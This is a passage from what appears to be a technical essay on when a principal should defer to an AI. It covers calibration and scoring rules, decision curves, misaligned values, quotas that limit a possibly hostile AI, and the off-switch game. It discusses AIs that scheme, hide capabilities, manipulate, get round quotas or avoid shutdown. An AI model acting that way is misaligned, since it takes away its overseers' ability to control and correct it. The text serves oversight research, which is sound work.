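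Underconfidence can also be harmless. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely and an agent whose credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. She is certain that it will rain if the agent's credence is 0.6 and that it won't if the credence is 0.4. She should let the agent decide any bet on rain, whatever the bet's threshold. If the bet gains 0.5 when it rains and loses 0.5 when it doesn't, the agent accepts only when it is going to rain, so deferring is worth 0.25 on average. At a threshold of 0.9 the agent always refuses, but she would have refused without its help, so she loses nothing by deferring.

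### Why an average score can miss the failure

Developers often judge a forecaster by a single average, such as the Brier score (lower is better). In the three-report example, the AI's expected Brier score is

0.3 × 0.1825 + 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.09 ≈ 0.178.

The principal's credence is always 0.51, so her expected score is 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.250. The AI is clearly more accurate by this measure, but she would lose by deferring to it at a threshold of 0.9.

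The loss from a decision is how much worse it does than the choice of someone who always knew whether the action was safe. If we scale the payoffs so that G + L = 1, then L = t and G = 1 − t. Going ahead with an unsafe action loses t, blocking a safe one loses 1 − t, and a correct choice loses nothing. A score that added up these losses for just one threshold would be proper, because nobody could expect to do better by misreporting their credence. But it would not be very informative, because it would treat all credences on the same side of the threshold alike.

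Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two options. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, builds up the central result from single decisions like the one above. A proper score is a weighted sum of the losses at all thresholds. If m(t) is the weight on threshold t, a report of P scores

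∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, from P to 1, if the action is safe, and

∫ t m(t) dt, from 0 to P, if it is unsafe.

A safe action incurs a loss at every threshold above P, where the AI would have blocked it, and an unsafe action does so at every threshold below P, where the AI would have gone ahead. Setting m(t) = 2 makes the total loss (1 − P)² for a safe action and P² for an unsafe one, which is the Brier score.

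Schervish's integral form required scoring rules to satisfy a continuity condition. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under somewhat restrictive assumptions, and Pruss (2026) found a simple version that needs neither derivatives nor continuity.

The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, so a large advantage at most thresholds can outweigh a failure at a few. In the example, the AI gains 0.0789 over the principal at the thresholds where deferring helps and loses only 0.0068 between 0.8 and 0.95. If it reported 0.8 whenever it now reports 0.95, it would be perfectly calibrated and would pass both checks at every threshold, but its Brier score would improve only from 0.178 to 0.171, a change a developer might well dismiss as unimportant.

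Other common scores weight thresholds differently. The logarithmic score, which penalises an AI heavily for being confident and wrong, gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.9 counts nearly three times as much as one of 0.5. The spherical score gives more weight to thresholds near 0.5. The AI scores better than the principal on all three.

| Score (lower is better) | AI | Principal |
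|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.178 | 0.250 |
| Logarithmic | 0.559 | 0.693 |
| Spherical | 0.197 | 0.293 |

A score that put nearly all its weight between 0.8 and 0.95 would favour the principal. Because of the equivalence between trust and accuracy that Dorst and colleagues describe, every failure of trust shows up in some score, though perhaps not in any that developers normally use.

Levinstein argues that the right weights depend on the decisions a person expects to face. Each threshold should count in proportion to how likely it is to come up and how much is at stake when it does. If you think there is a 1% chance that your house will burn down this year, you will probably pay much more for insurance than if you think the chance is 0.01%. But it makes practically no difference whether you put the chance at one in a million or one in ten million. A score for these credences should therefore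 give a lot of weight to fairly low thresholds and very little to extremely low ones.

Suppose 90% of the principal's decisions have a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 1, and the other 10% have a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 9. Deferring on all of them is worth an average of 0.9 × 0.26 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.204 per decision, while deciding them herself is worth 0.018. If she has to make one choice for all of them, she should defer. Herrmann and colleagues use this kind of average to decide whether to delegate when nobody knows in advance which problems will come up. But if she can recognise the riskier decisions, she should leave the AI off for those, which raises the average to 0.234.

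The average value of deferring also depends on the size of the stakes. If the riskier decisions had a gain of 10 against a loss of 90, their threshold would still be 0.9, but deferring on every decision would be worth an average of 0.234 − 0.3 = −0.066. The riskier decisions, though only a tenth of the total, would make always deferring worse than never deferring.

### Plotting every threshold

The principal can avoid choosing weights by looking at each threshold separately. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) does this with a *Murphy diagram*, which plots each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score, and so in every decision that depends on the forecast. The Brier score is twice the area under a forecaster's curve.

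Medical researchers use a similar plot called a *decision curve*. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 because the usual statistics did not directly tell doctors whether a prediction model was worth using. The curve shows a model's *net benefit* at each threshold, compared with treating every patient and treating none. In terms of safe and unsafe actions, the net benefit is

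(share of cases that are safe and allowed) − (share that are unsafe and allowed) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals L/G, so net benefit is the value of deferring when the gain is 1. Treating every patient corresponds to letting every action proceed, and treating none to switching the AI off.

The table gives points from both plots for the three-report example. The two middle columns are for the Murphy diagram, where gain and loss add up to 1, and the last two are for the decision curve, where the gain is 1.

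| Threshold | Loss for a gain of 1 | AI's average loss | Principal's average loss | Value of deferring | Value of letting everything proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.10 | −0.63 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0 | −1.45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.081 | 0.051 | −0.30 | −3.90 |
| 0.97 | 32.3 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | −15.3 |

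In the Murphy diagram, the AI's curve rises above the principal's just after 0.8 and rejoins it after 0.95. In the decision curve, the value of deferring is negative over the same range. It reaches its minimum of −0.9 at exactly 0.95, where the AI still acts on its highest report and each mistake loses 19 times as much as a success gains.

The decision curve and the Murphy diagram contain the same information. The decision curve directly shows when switching the AI off would be better. The Murphy diagram is more convenient for comparing two AI systems over the whole range of thresholds, because its losses stay between 0 and 1, while the decision curve can drop very steeply as the threshold approaches 1.

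Measures of how well a model ranks cases will not reveal the failure either. A common one is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. The AI's AUC is 0.79, and it would be the same if the AI reported 0.8 instead of 0.95, because the order of its reports would not change.

*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes a real case of this kind. Nam and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. To choose between them, a doctor also needs to know how each performs at the level of risk that would justify a biopsy.

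If two forecasters both used their information perfectly, and one had all of the other's information and more, the better-informed one would do at least as well at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues point out that real forecasts are rarely ideal in this way, and that the information behind one forecast often doesn't include everything behind the other. The curves can then cross, so which forecaster is better depends on the decision.

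Murphy diagrams also work for estimates of a quantity, with a cost in place of the threshold. Suppose an AI estimates that a project will bring in 100, but it brings in 70. If the AI invests whenever its estimate is above the cost, it makes a mistake only when the cost is between 70 and 100. At a cost of 80, for example, it invests and loses 10. The squared error of 900 is twice the sum of its losses over all possible costs. A principal can therefore test an AI's estimates of what projects are worth by looking for the costs at which it does worse than she would.

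### What to do about a failure

Once the principal has found the range of decisions where trust fails, the simplest response is to leave the AI off for those decisions and defer to it on the rest. If she doesn't use the AI's reports in that range, her only other option is to let everything proceed, which is even worse.

She could also correct the reports by treating every 0.95 as 0.8 before comparing it with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, this raises the value of deferring to the AI from −0.3 to 0, and it leaves the value unchanged at thresholds where the original AI passed. The correction would stop working if the AI changed how it reported, for instance because it had learned that higher reports got more of its proposals approved.

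A correction cannot add information that the AI doesn't have. With only three reports, the principal can't tell which of the actions rated at 0.95 are safe, so she gains nothing from the AI at a threshold of 0.9. To benefit at that threshold, she would need an AI that could distinguish between some of those actions, or evidence of her own, such as which actions affect the servers.

### How many cases the checks need

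So far the principal has known exactly how often each report is correct. In practice, she would have to estimate this from a sample. If a fraction s of the actions in some group is safe, the safe share she observes in n independent cases typically differs from s by about one *standard error*, √(s(1 − s)/n).

Suppose she wants to know whether the actions that the AI rates at 0.95 are safe often enough to meet a threshold of 0.9. If 80% of them are actually safe, her estimate from n cases has a standard error of 0.4/√n. She needs 64 cases for the gap of 0.1 between 80% and 90% to equal two standard errors. Only 30% of proposals get this rating, so she would have to follow up about 213 proposals to collect 64 cases.

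Even 64 cases may not be enough. About half of the time, she would see more than 80% of them turn out safe, and 90% would still be within two standard errors of the observed rate. With about 130 cases, she would detect the problem roughly four times out of five.

Much less evidence is needed to show that the AI is useful at equal stakes. About 40 proposals would be enough to put the value of deferring two standard errors above both switching off and letting everything proceed. After a trial of 50 proposals, a principal could therefore have good grounds for deferring on small decisions but still know very little about the large ones.

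The number of cases she needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, and separating 80% from 82% would take about 1,600 highly rated cases. But mistakes this close to the threshold are less harmful. If the possible gain from a proposal is 1, deferring to the AI loses only about 0.03 per proposal at a threshold of 0.82, compared with 0.3 at a threshold of 0.9.

When the principal tests many thresholds, the AI may also appear to fail at one of them by chance. Ehm and colleagues add 95% confidence bands to a Murphy diagram that compares two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm. The bands apply to each threshold separately, so there is more than a 5% chance that the true curve lies outside them at some threshold. If the principal searches the whole curve for failures, she should use new cases to confirm any she finds. If she already knows which stakes she will face, she can avoid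 the problem by testing only the thresholds that correspond to them.

Very high thresholds require far more evidence. Suppose an action would gain 1 or lose 999, so t = 0.999, and the principal wants 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 of the actions the AI allows are unsafe. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so she needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If she sees one failure, she needs about 4,700 cases in total.

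This is a stricter standard than the check on allowed actions, which only requires her own probability of safety to be at least t. If she starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 998 safe cases in a row raise her probability that the next one will be safe to 0.999. She would need more cases if she had reason to suspect the AI at the start, and fewer if she already had good evidence that it was reliable. The stricter standard is useful when she has to convince other people, who may not share her starting point.

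All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the AI will face later. The principal may learn little more from three thousand versions of the same problem than from one. Schervish distinguishes between finding out who has forecast better in the past and deciding who will forecast better in the future, and warns that a method suited to one purpose may not suit the other. The principal's checks serve the second purpose. If she tests the AI on routine proposals and then uses it in an emergency, she may not know what its reports mean there, even if it has a long record of success.

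Collecting the cases may also be impractical. If the AI gives its highest rating to only 1 in 100 proposals, she would have to look at about 300,000 proposals to find 3,000 with that rating. And if a single failure would be a disaster, she cannot test the AI by letting it act and counting the failures. She would need simulations, or actions whose safety she can establish in some other way.

Changing the decision may be easier. If she can reduce the possible loss from 999 to 9, for example by starting with a small, reversible trial, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.9. By the same 95% standard, she needs only 29 cases without a failure.

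## When the AI's values may differ from the principal's

An AI could be accurate enough to pass every check in the previous section and still choose badly for the principal because its values differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues therefore model a principal who is unsure of the AI's values and *reach* (the range of options and problems open to it), as well as its beliefs. They find that letting an AI decide everything requires almost perfect agreement on values, while letting it decide one kind of problem may require much less.

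### Deferring on every problem

The principal has credences π and a utility function u. In each possible state of the world ω, the AI has credences P_ω and a utility function V_ω. The principal doesn't know which state is true, so she doesn't know what the AI believes or wants. Let C_ω be the set of states in which the AI has the same credences and utility function as in ω. If she learns that the true state is in C_ω, she learns the credences and utility function on which the AI bases its choices.

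Herrmann and colleagues assume that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. Their theorem is that she should then be willing to defer on every problem if and only if, for all acts a and b and every state ω,

E_π[u(a) | C_ω] > E_π[u(b) | C_ω] implies E_ω[V_ω(a)] > E_ω[V_ω(b)].

If the principal would prefer a to b once she learned what drives the AI, the AI must prefer a to b too. Also, whenever the AI thinks X is more likely than Y, she must come to think X is at least as likely as Y.

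Suppose a principal is 95% sure that an AI shares her values, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is hasty, meaning that it cares mainly about speed. She can choose between a quick job and a careful one herself, or let the AI choose. If the AI is hasty, the quick job is worth 2 to her and the careful one is worth 5. Otherwise, both are worth the same. A hasty AI knows that it is hasty and chooses the quick job, so deferring loses her 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average compared with choosing the careful job herself. An AI that shares her values cannot make up for this loss, because its choice makes no difference to her. For any chance of disagreement above zero, there is a problem like this in which she does better by not deferring.

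The other direction is simpler. If the two rankings always match, the AI picks an act that she would also rank highest if she knew what drove it, so she cannot expect to lose by deferring. (This requires that the AI's way of breaking ties doesn't happen to track the state.)

The theorem is so demanding partly because "every problem" includes contrived ones, such as bets on the AI's own motives. It also depends on the assumption that the AI is certain of itself, which the earlier two-state AI is not. The principal totally trusts that AI, so if it shares her values she should let it decide anything, even though it refuses some bets that she would take if she knew its credence. She can therefore value an AI that doubts itself without sharing its ranking.

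### Deferring on one kind of problem

Herrmann and colleagues use two examples to show that better knowledge can outweigh a difference in values. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and see doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like.

The three-report AI from the previous section shows how much difference in values the principal can tolerate. Suppose its reports are now accurate, so that 95% of the actions it rates at 0.95 are safe, and likewise for 0.6 and 0.1. But it counts every loss as half what the principal would lose. If a safe action gains 1 and an unsafe one loses L, her threshold is L/(1 + L) and the AI's is L/(2 + L).

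| Possible loss | Her threshold | AI's threshold | Value of deferring | Value if the AI shared her values | Value without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.255 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.165 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in values changes the AI's choice only when one of its reports falls between the two thresholds. With a loss of 1 or 9, no report does, so the misalignment is harmless. With a loss of 2, the AI allows actions rated at 0.6 that the principal would block, but she still does better by deferring than by leaving the AI off. Deferring is worse than not deferring only if the possible loss is more than 19 and at most 38 times the gain. A principal who knows her decisions fall outside that range can defer to this AI, although she could not let it decide everything.

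### Scoring an AI in advance

For a principal who must decide whether to defer before she knows which problems will come up, Herrmann and colleagues propose a score for gambles that she can accept or refuse. As in the previous section, the *loss* from a mistake is how much worse it does than the right choice. If she and the AI would face the same problems, she should defer when the AI's expected loss is no higher than hers. Comparing expected payoffs gives the same answer, because each one's expected payoff is the expected payoff of perfect choices minus their expected loss.

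If they would face different problems, comparing losses is not enough, because perfect choices would earn different amounts. Herrmann and colleagues then use a *net score*, which is the expected loss minus the expected gain from good gambles accepted, so a lower score is better.

This score counts an accepted good gamble twice, as a gain and as a missed opportunity avoided, but counts an accepted bad gamble only once. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win 6 or lose 10. Accepting it has an expected payoff of −2 and a net score of 5 − 3 = 2, while refusing it has a payoff of 0 and a net score of 3. Lower scores are better, so the score ranks accepting above refusing, although accepting loses money on average. Herrmann and colleagues also count a correct refusal as a gain in their first two worked examples. That restores the right order when the payoffs are the same for both parties, but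 it doubles the apparent difference.

We can avoid the problem by checking the examples with plain expected payoffs. In the first example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. The principal can open it and receive that amount, or leave it shut and receive 0. On her own, she opens it, for an expected payoff of 2. The AI can first look inside another box and rule out one of the three values. But the AI values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability.

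Over the twelve equally likely cases, deferring earns an average of 23/12, or about 1.92. She should therefore keep the decision, as Herrmann and colleagues conclude, but only by a small margin. The gap looks much wider in their scores of −2 for her and −0.92 for the AI, partly because of an error in adding up the AI's gains. An AI with the same information and her values would have earned 2.33, so in this example the misalignment is what makes deferring the worse choice.

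In the second example, the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225. The principal expects to lose 12.5 by opening it, so on her own she leaves it shut. The AI again rules out one value, but it judges each payoff by the square root of its size, keeping the sign, so the payoffs become −20, 5, 10 and 15. Herrmann and colleagues describe the AI as averse to risk, but this scale shrinks the large loss more than the gains, so the AI takes some gambles she would refuse.

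| | Principal alone | Deferring to this AI | Deferring to an AI with her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| Second box, no fee | 0 | 22.9 | 29.2 |
| Second box, fee of 50 | 0 | −27.1 | −20.8 |

The AI charges a fixed fee of 50, which is more than its help is worth, so she should leave the box shut. Even if she paid the fee only when the AI opened the box, she would lose about 2.1 on average.

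Herrmann and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, giving the AI a net score of −58.3 and her −12.5, where lower is better. The version in the July 2026 conference proceedings keeps both figures. The AI's score omits the fee. An appendix to the longer version charges the fee whenever the AI opens the box, which changes the score to −33.3. The AI still appears to be the better choice because the score counts the benefit of its decisions twice and the fee only once. Deferring would be right with any fee below 22.9, so a corrected example still supports their general point that a misaligned AI can be worth using.

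### Reach

An AI may also be able to take on problems that the principal never could. In a third example from Herrmann and colleagues, the AI shares the principal's beliefs and values but can open two more boxes than she can.

| Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | AI only |
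| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | AI only |

Each faces one of their available boxes at random and leaves the third one shut. She earns an average of 2/3 and the AI earns 9.5/5 = 1.9, so she should defer. She would still gain by deferring if she paid a fee of up to 1.23. The margin looks like 1.46 by the net score, so a principal who relied on that score might agree to a fee of 1.3 and lose money.

Even a hostile AI can be useful if it has enough reach. If it wanted to hurt the principal but had to open one of the last two boxes, it would choose the one worth 2.5 on average, which is still better than her best box. But reach can also be harmful. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI might have options a human lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and that only an AI might bring about some situations, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A principal who would trust an AI with any of her own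 problems may still have reason to keep it away from problems like these.

The principal could also learn from experience whether deferring gives better results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses between deferring and acting herself, using a standard algorithm that favours options with high or still uncertain returns. The algorithm settled on the better policy when the boxes' payoffs didn't vary much. The researchers add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since even one mistake may be unacceptable.

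### Limiting an AI that may be an opponent

All of these averages require probabilities for the AI's possible values, which the principal may not have. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) compares only the best case, in which the AI shares the principal's aims, and the worst case, in which it tries to do her as much harm as possible. The model is about deciding whom to treat. Treating someone gains 1 if the treatment works and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the break-even probability of success is 1/2. The principal knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which people. The AI can use further data, such as scans or genetic markers, to tell them apart.

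The principal can limit the AI by setting a quota for each group and letting the AI choose who fills it. She can also restrict the AI's data so that no one's estimated chance of benefiting can fall below a lower bound or rise above an upper one.

Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment, and the principal sets a quota of 4/9 but doesn't restrict the data. An aligned AI treats exactly the people who benefit, for a gain of 4/9. A hostile AI treats the same number of people, none of whom benefit, for a loss of 4/9. Without the quota, it could treat all 5/9 who don't benefit. Fudenberg and Liang plot the best and worst cases that different limits make possible, and call the undominated combinations the *risk-reward frontier*. With quotas alone, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, so each extra unit of gain in the best case adds a unit of loss in the worst case. The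 principal should therefore use the AI only if she gives the best case more weight than the worst.

Restricting the data improves this trade. Suppose the data can show that someone is certain to benefit, but can never show that anyone's chance is below 1/3. At most 1/6 of the group can then be certain to benefit, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9, and she sets the quota at 1/6. An aligned AI gains 1/6. A hostile one picks people with a chance of 1/3 and loses 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/18. She now gets three units of best-case gain for each unit of worst-case loss. If she gives the worst case a weight of 5/8, using the AI is worth

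3/8 × 1/6 − 5/8 × 1/18 = 1/36,

whereas with a quota of 4/9 and unrestricted data it would have been worth −1/9.

The best restriction limits only one kind of evidence. In a group where most people would not benefit from treatment, without the AI the principal would treat nobody, so an aligned AI helps by finding the exceptions. It needs evidence of benefit to do that, while a hostile AI needs evidence of harm to pick its victims. The principal should therefore limit evidence of harm and leave evidence of benefit unrestricted. In a group where most people would benefit, she would treat everyone by default, so an aligned AI helps by finding the people she should not treat. She should then limit evidence of benefit and leave evidence of harm unrestricted.

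Fudenberg and Liang also show that she should first hand the AI the groups where the share who benefit is closest to the break-even threshold, because the data restrictions protect her best there. In this model, she should rely on the AI in a group as long as her weight on the worst case is below 1/(2m), where m is the share of people with the more common outcome.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Rely on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
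|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

If she asked the AI for probabilities and treated everyone it rated above 1/2, she would do no better than with a quota and could do worse, because a hostile AI could then influence how many people she treats as well as which ones.

The model allows only complete agreement or complete opposition between the AI's values and the principal's, so it does not cover the AI in the earlier table that counts losses at half. It covers a single round, so the principal cannot learn from the results. She must also know the most that the data could reveal, which is difficult if the AI finds patterns that people have missed. Fudenberg and Liang leave deriving such bounds from real data to future work.

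The principal may also misjudge what the AI can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. An agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks, so a principal who tests an AI may underestimate what it can do.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

A quota protects the principal only if the AI cannot get around it. Cleo Nardo's *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between handing over *trust* and handing over *decisions*, which separates this problem from that of deferring. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to do them serious harm, even though it could. They hand over decisions when the AI's choices determine what happens, even if a person still signs off on them.

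Trusting an AI with access is different from letting it make decisions. A company might give an AI full access to its servers but have it carry out only what the staff ask for. A committee might approve whatever an AI recommends, even though the AI may have no access to anything. In the off-switch game, the principal is trusting the AI when the AI could act without permission, and is handing over decisions when the principal lets the AI's proposals stand.

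Giving an AI access to a company's systems and deferring to its judgement carry different risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI with access would cause the company a loss of 1,000. Granting access then causes an average loss of 10. A hostile AI with access can do this damage even if the company never defers to it, so deferring adds little further risk from hostility. The company may therefore be right to defer even if it was wrong to grant access. Conversely, an AI that would never deceive or disobey anyone may be safe to trust with access, but may still take bigger risks than the company would like if left to decide.

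Redwood Research defines full deference as relying on the AI for everything while being unable to stop it if it turned out to be hostile. Both the reliance and the loss of control can also be partial. For instance, people might let AI systems do safety research while humans continue to make the strategic choices. Redwood Research would defer fully once that seemed better than the alternatives, and warns that deferring at that point could still be extremely risky if time were running out. Similarly, in the power-grid example, a bad "off" outcome lowers the threshold for deferring.

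### Whether an imperfect AI can improve its successors

The stakes are highest when the decision is how to build the next AI. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that the first AI need not be perfect for this task. An agent generally prefers to build agents that share its own preferences, so any distortion in its version of the overseer's preferences will persist or grow. A corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it knows them only roughly. Its successors should then be closer to what the overseer wants, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin from anywhere inside it.

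Redwood Research extends the idea to a "Basin of Good Deference". The AIs would also need enough competence and judgement to avoid disastrous mistakes while they improve the next generation of AIs. Redwood suggests that a reasonable target is judgement on a par with top human experts, which the AIs must maintain through work that would take people decades.

The argument depends on how well each generation of AI removes inherited flaws. Suppose an AI's flaws do 10 units of harm, and each new generation removes half of the flaws it inherits but adds others that do 2 units. The harm falls to 7, then 5.5, and settles at 4. If each generation removes only a tenth, the harm rises to 11, then 11.9, and approaches 20. The starting AI is equally flawed in both cases, so people would need to know how well it finds and fixes flaws as well as how flawed it is.

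Redwood Research is fairly confident that some such basin exists but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. It guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a lead of about a month. This assumes that the first AIs are not scheming, which Redwood considers a large part of the difficulty. It also recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are more likely to scheme.

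Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) objects to the basin metaphor. Gillen describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand what went wrong and fix it. Unlike a ball rolling downhill, this process continues only while someone can detect the flaws. It might stop well before the AI is safe if the remaining flaws appear only in situations nobody has tested.

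Flaws could go unnoticed even if the AI is trying to help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments without intending sabotage. One reason is that people may misjudge how far separate pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose a dangerous flaw has a 50% chance of slipping past each of ten tests. The flaw slips past all ten about one time in a thousand if the tests are independent, but half the time if they share the same blind spot, even though no single result is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make such errors too, but expect the AI's errors to be harder to find, partly because its training optimises more strongly for human approval.

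How serious this is depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science and which people are fairly good at evaluating, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate by doing little more than thinking about whether an argument is right. There is already evidence that AI can do empirical alignment research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found training methods that reduced common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, without making the model less capable. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

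That last result is encouraging for the basin argument because a method developed on one model also worked on a bigger one. But benchmarks could measure those failures, whereas Redwood Research expects making further deference go well to be an open-ended task that is hard for people to check. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, also disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as much as AI capabilities do. If alignment research falls behind, each generation of AI may add flaws faster than it removes them.

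The AIs might notice this themselves. Nardo suggests that they could hand decisions back to people, for example if they could not make more capable successors trustworthy, or if they were misaligned but honest enough to admit it. Nardo thinks this is likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions while AIs are in charge.

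## When the AI knows something the human does not

In the 2016 off-switch game, the AI loses nothing by leaving the decision to the human, because she knows everything it knows. In Garber and colleagues' *partially observable off-switch game*, the human is still perfectly rational and the two still share one payoff, but each sees only part of the situation. The best joint plan can then be for the AI to act without waiting for the human's decision.

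### Deleting some files

In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. Only the AI knows which kind it has, and it cannot tell her. It can run the code, discard it, or let her decide whether to run it. The payoff is 0 if the code doesn't run.

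| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, letting the code run has an expected payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

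The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for the user's decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The user stops modern code on version 1.0, for 0, and allows it on version 2.0, for 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other plan. If the AI waited with legacy code too, the user would stop it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails.

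Under the better plan, the AI waits only when the code is modern, so the user also learns from its waiting that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as an implicit message. If the user has version 1.0, she can infer that the code would crash her computer.

### When one of them knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human has all of the AI's relevant information, there is a best plan in which the AI always waits. They also prove that if the AI has all of the human's relevant information, there is a best plan in which the AI never waits. The better-informed party must know everything relevant that the other knows, but not everything about the situation.

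The first result extends the off-switch theorem to a human who is unsure of some facts. The second means that a fully informed AI never needs to wait. Waiting need not do any harm, though, because the AI could drop every bad action and propose every good one, and a human who understood this would allow everything it proposed.

Both results assume that the shared payoff captures what the human wants. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of her preferences. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff could then be doing something she would object to.

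### More information can mean less waiting

Giving either party more information, or letting them send more messages, never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, because they can always ignore the additions and carry on as before. An AI can always wait for a human who knows everything it knows, but making the human better informed does not always give the AI more reason to wait. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file game, where all six combinations are equally likely.

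| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version number. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it on the other two, where it loses money on average. The AI does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full number, she will also allow the code on version 1.1, where code B gains more than code A loses. But this makes her a worse judge of code A, because she now allows it on version 1.1, where it loses 2, and still stops it on version 1.0, where it gains 1. The AI therefore runs code A at once and waits only with code B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. If it kept waiting with both, the average would be 7/6.

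Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a program. This always helps a novice programmer, but helps an expert only if there are many bugs. An AI that can tell "few", "some" and "many" bugs apart acts without waiting only when there are many. One that cannot tell "some" from "many" acts without waiting in both cases, because the benefit when there are many bugs outweighs the harm to experts when there are some.

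Extra messages can have the same effect. In the next table, the user has one of four systems, the AI has one of three pieces of code, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI cannot send messages, it always waits, and the user allows the code only on system 4, for an average of 5. If it can send one of two messages, it tells her whether it has X or Y, and when it has Z, it runs it without waiting. This raises the average to 6.6. With three messages, it can always tell her which code it has, so it always waits, and the average rises to 6.9.

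These are Garber and colleagues' payoffs, rescaled, except that code Z gains 3 instead of 2 on system 3. With a gain of 2, an AI with two messages does equally well by always waiting, so their example does not quite prove the claim. Raising the gain to 3 makes acting on Z strictly better.

Designers cannot assume that better information or communication will make an AI more willing to wait. Garber and colleagues built their examples to show this, and they leave open whether such cases are common. They also show that finding the best joint plan is computationally hard in general, so a real human and AI may not find it.

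### A human who ignores the AI's choice

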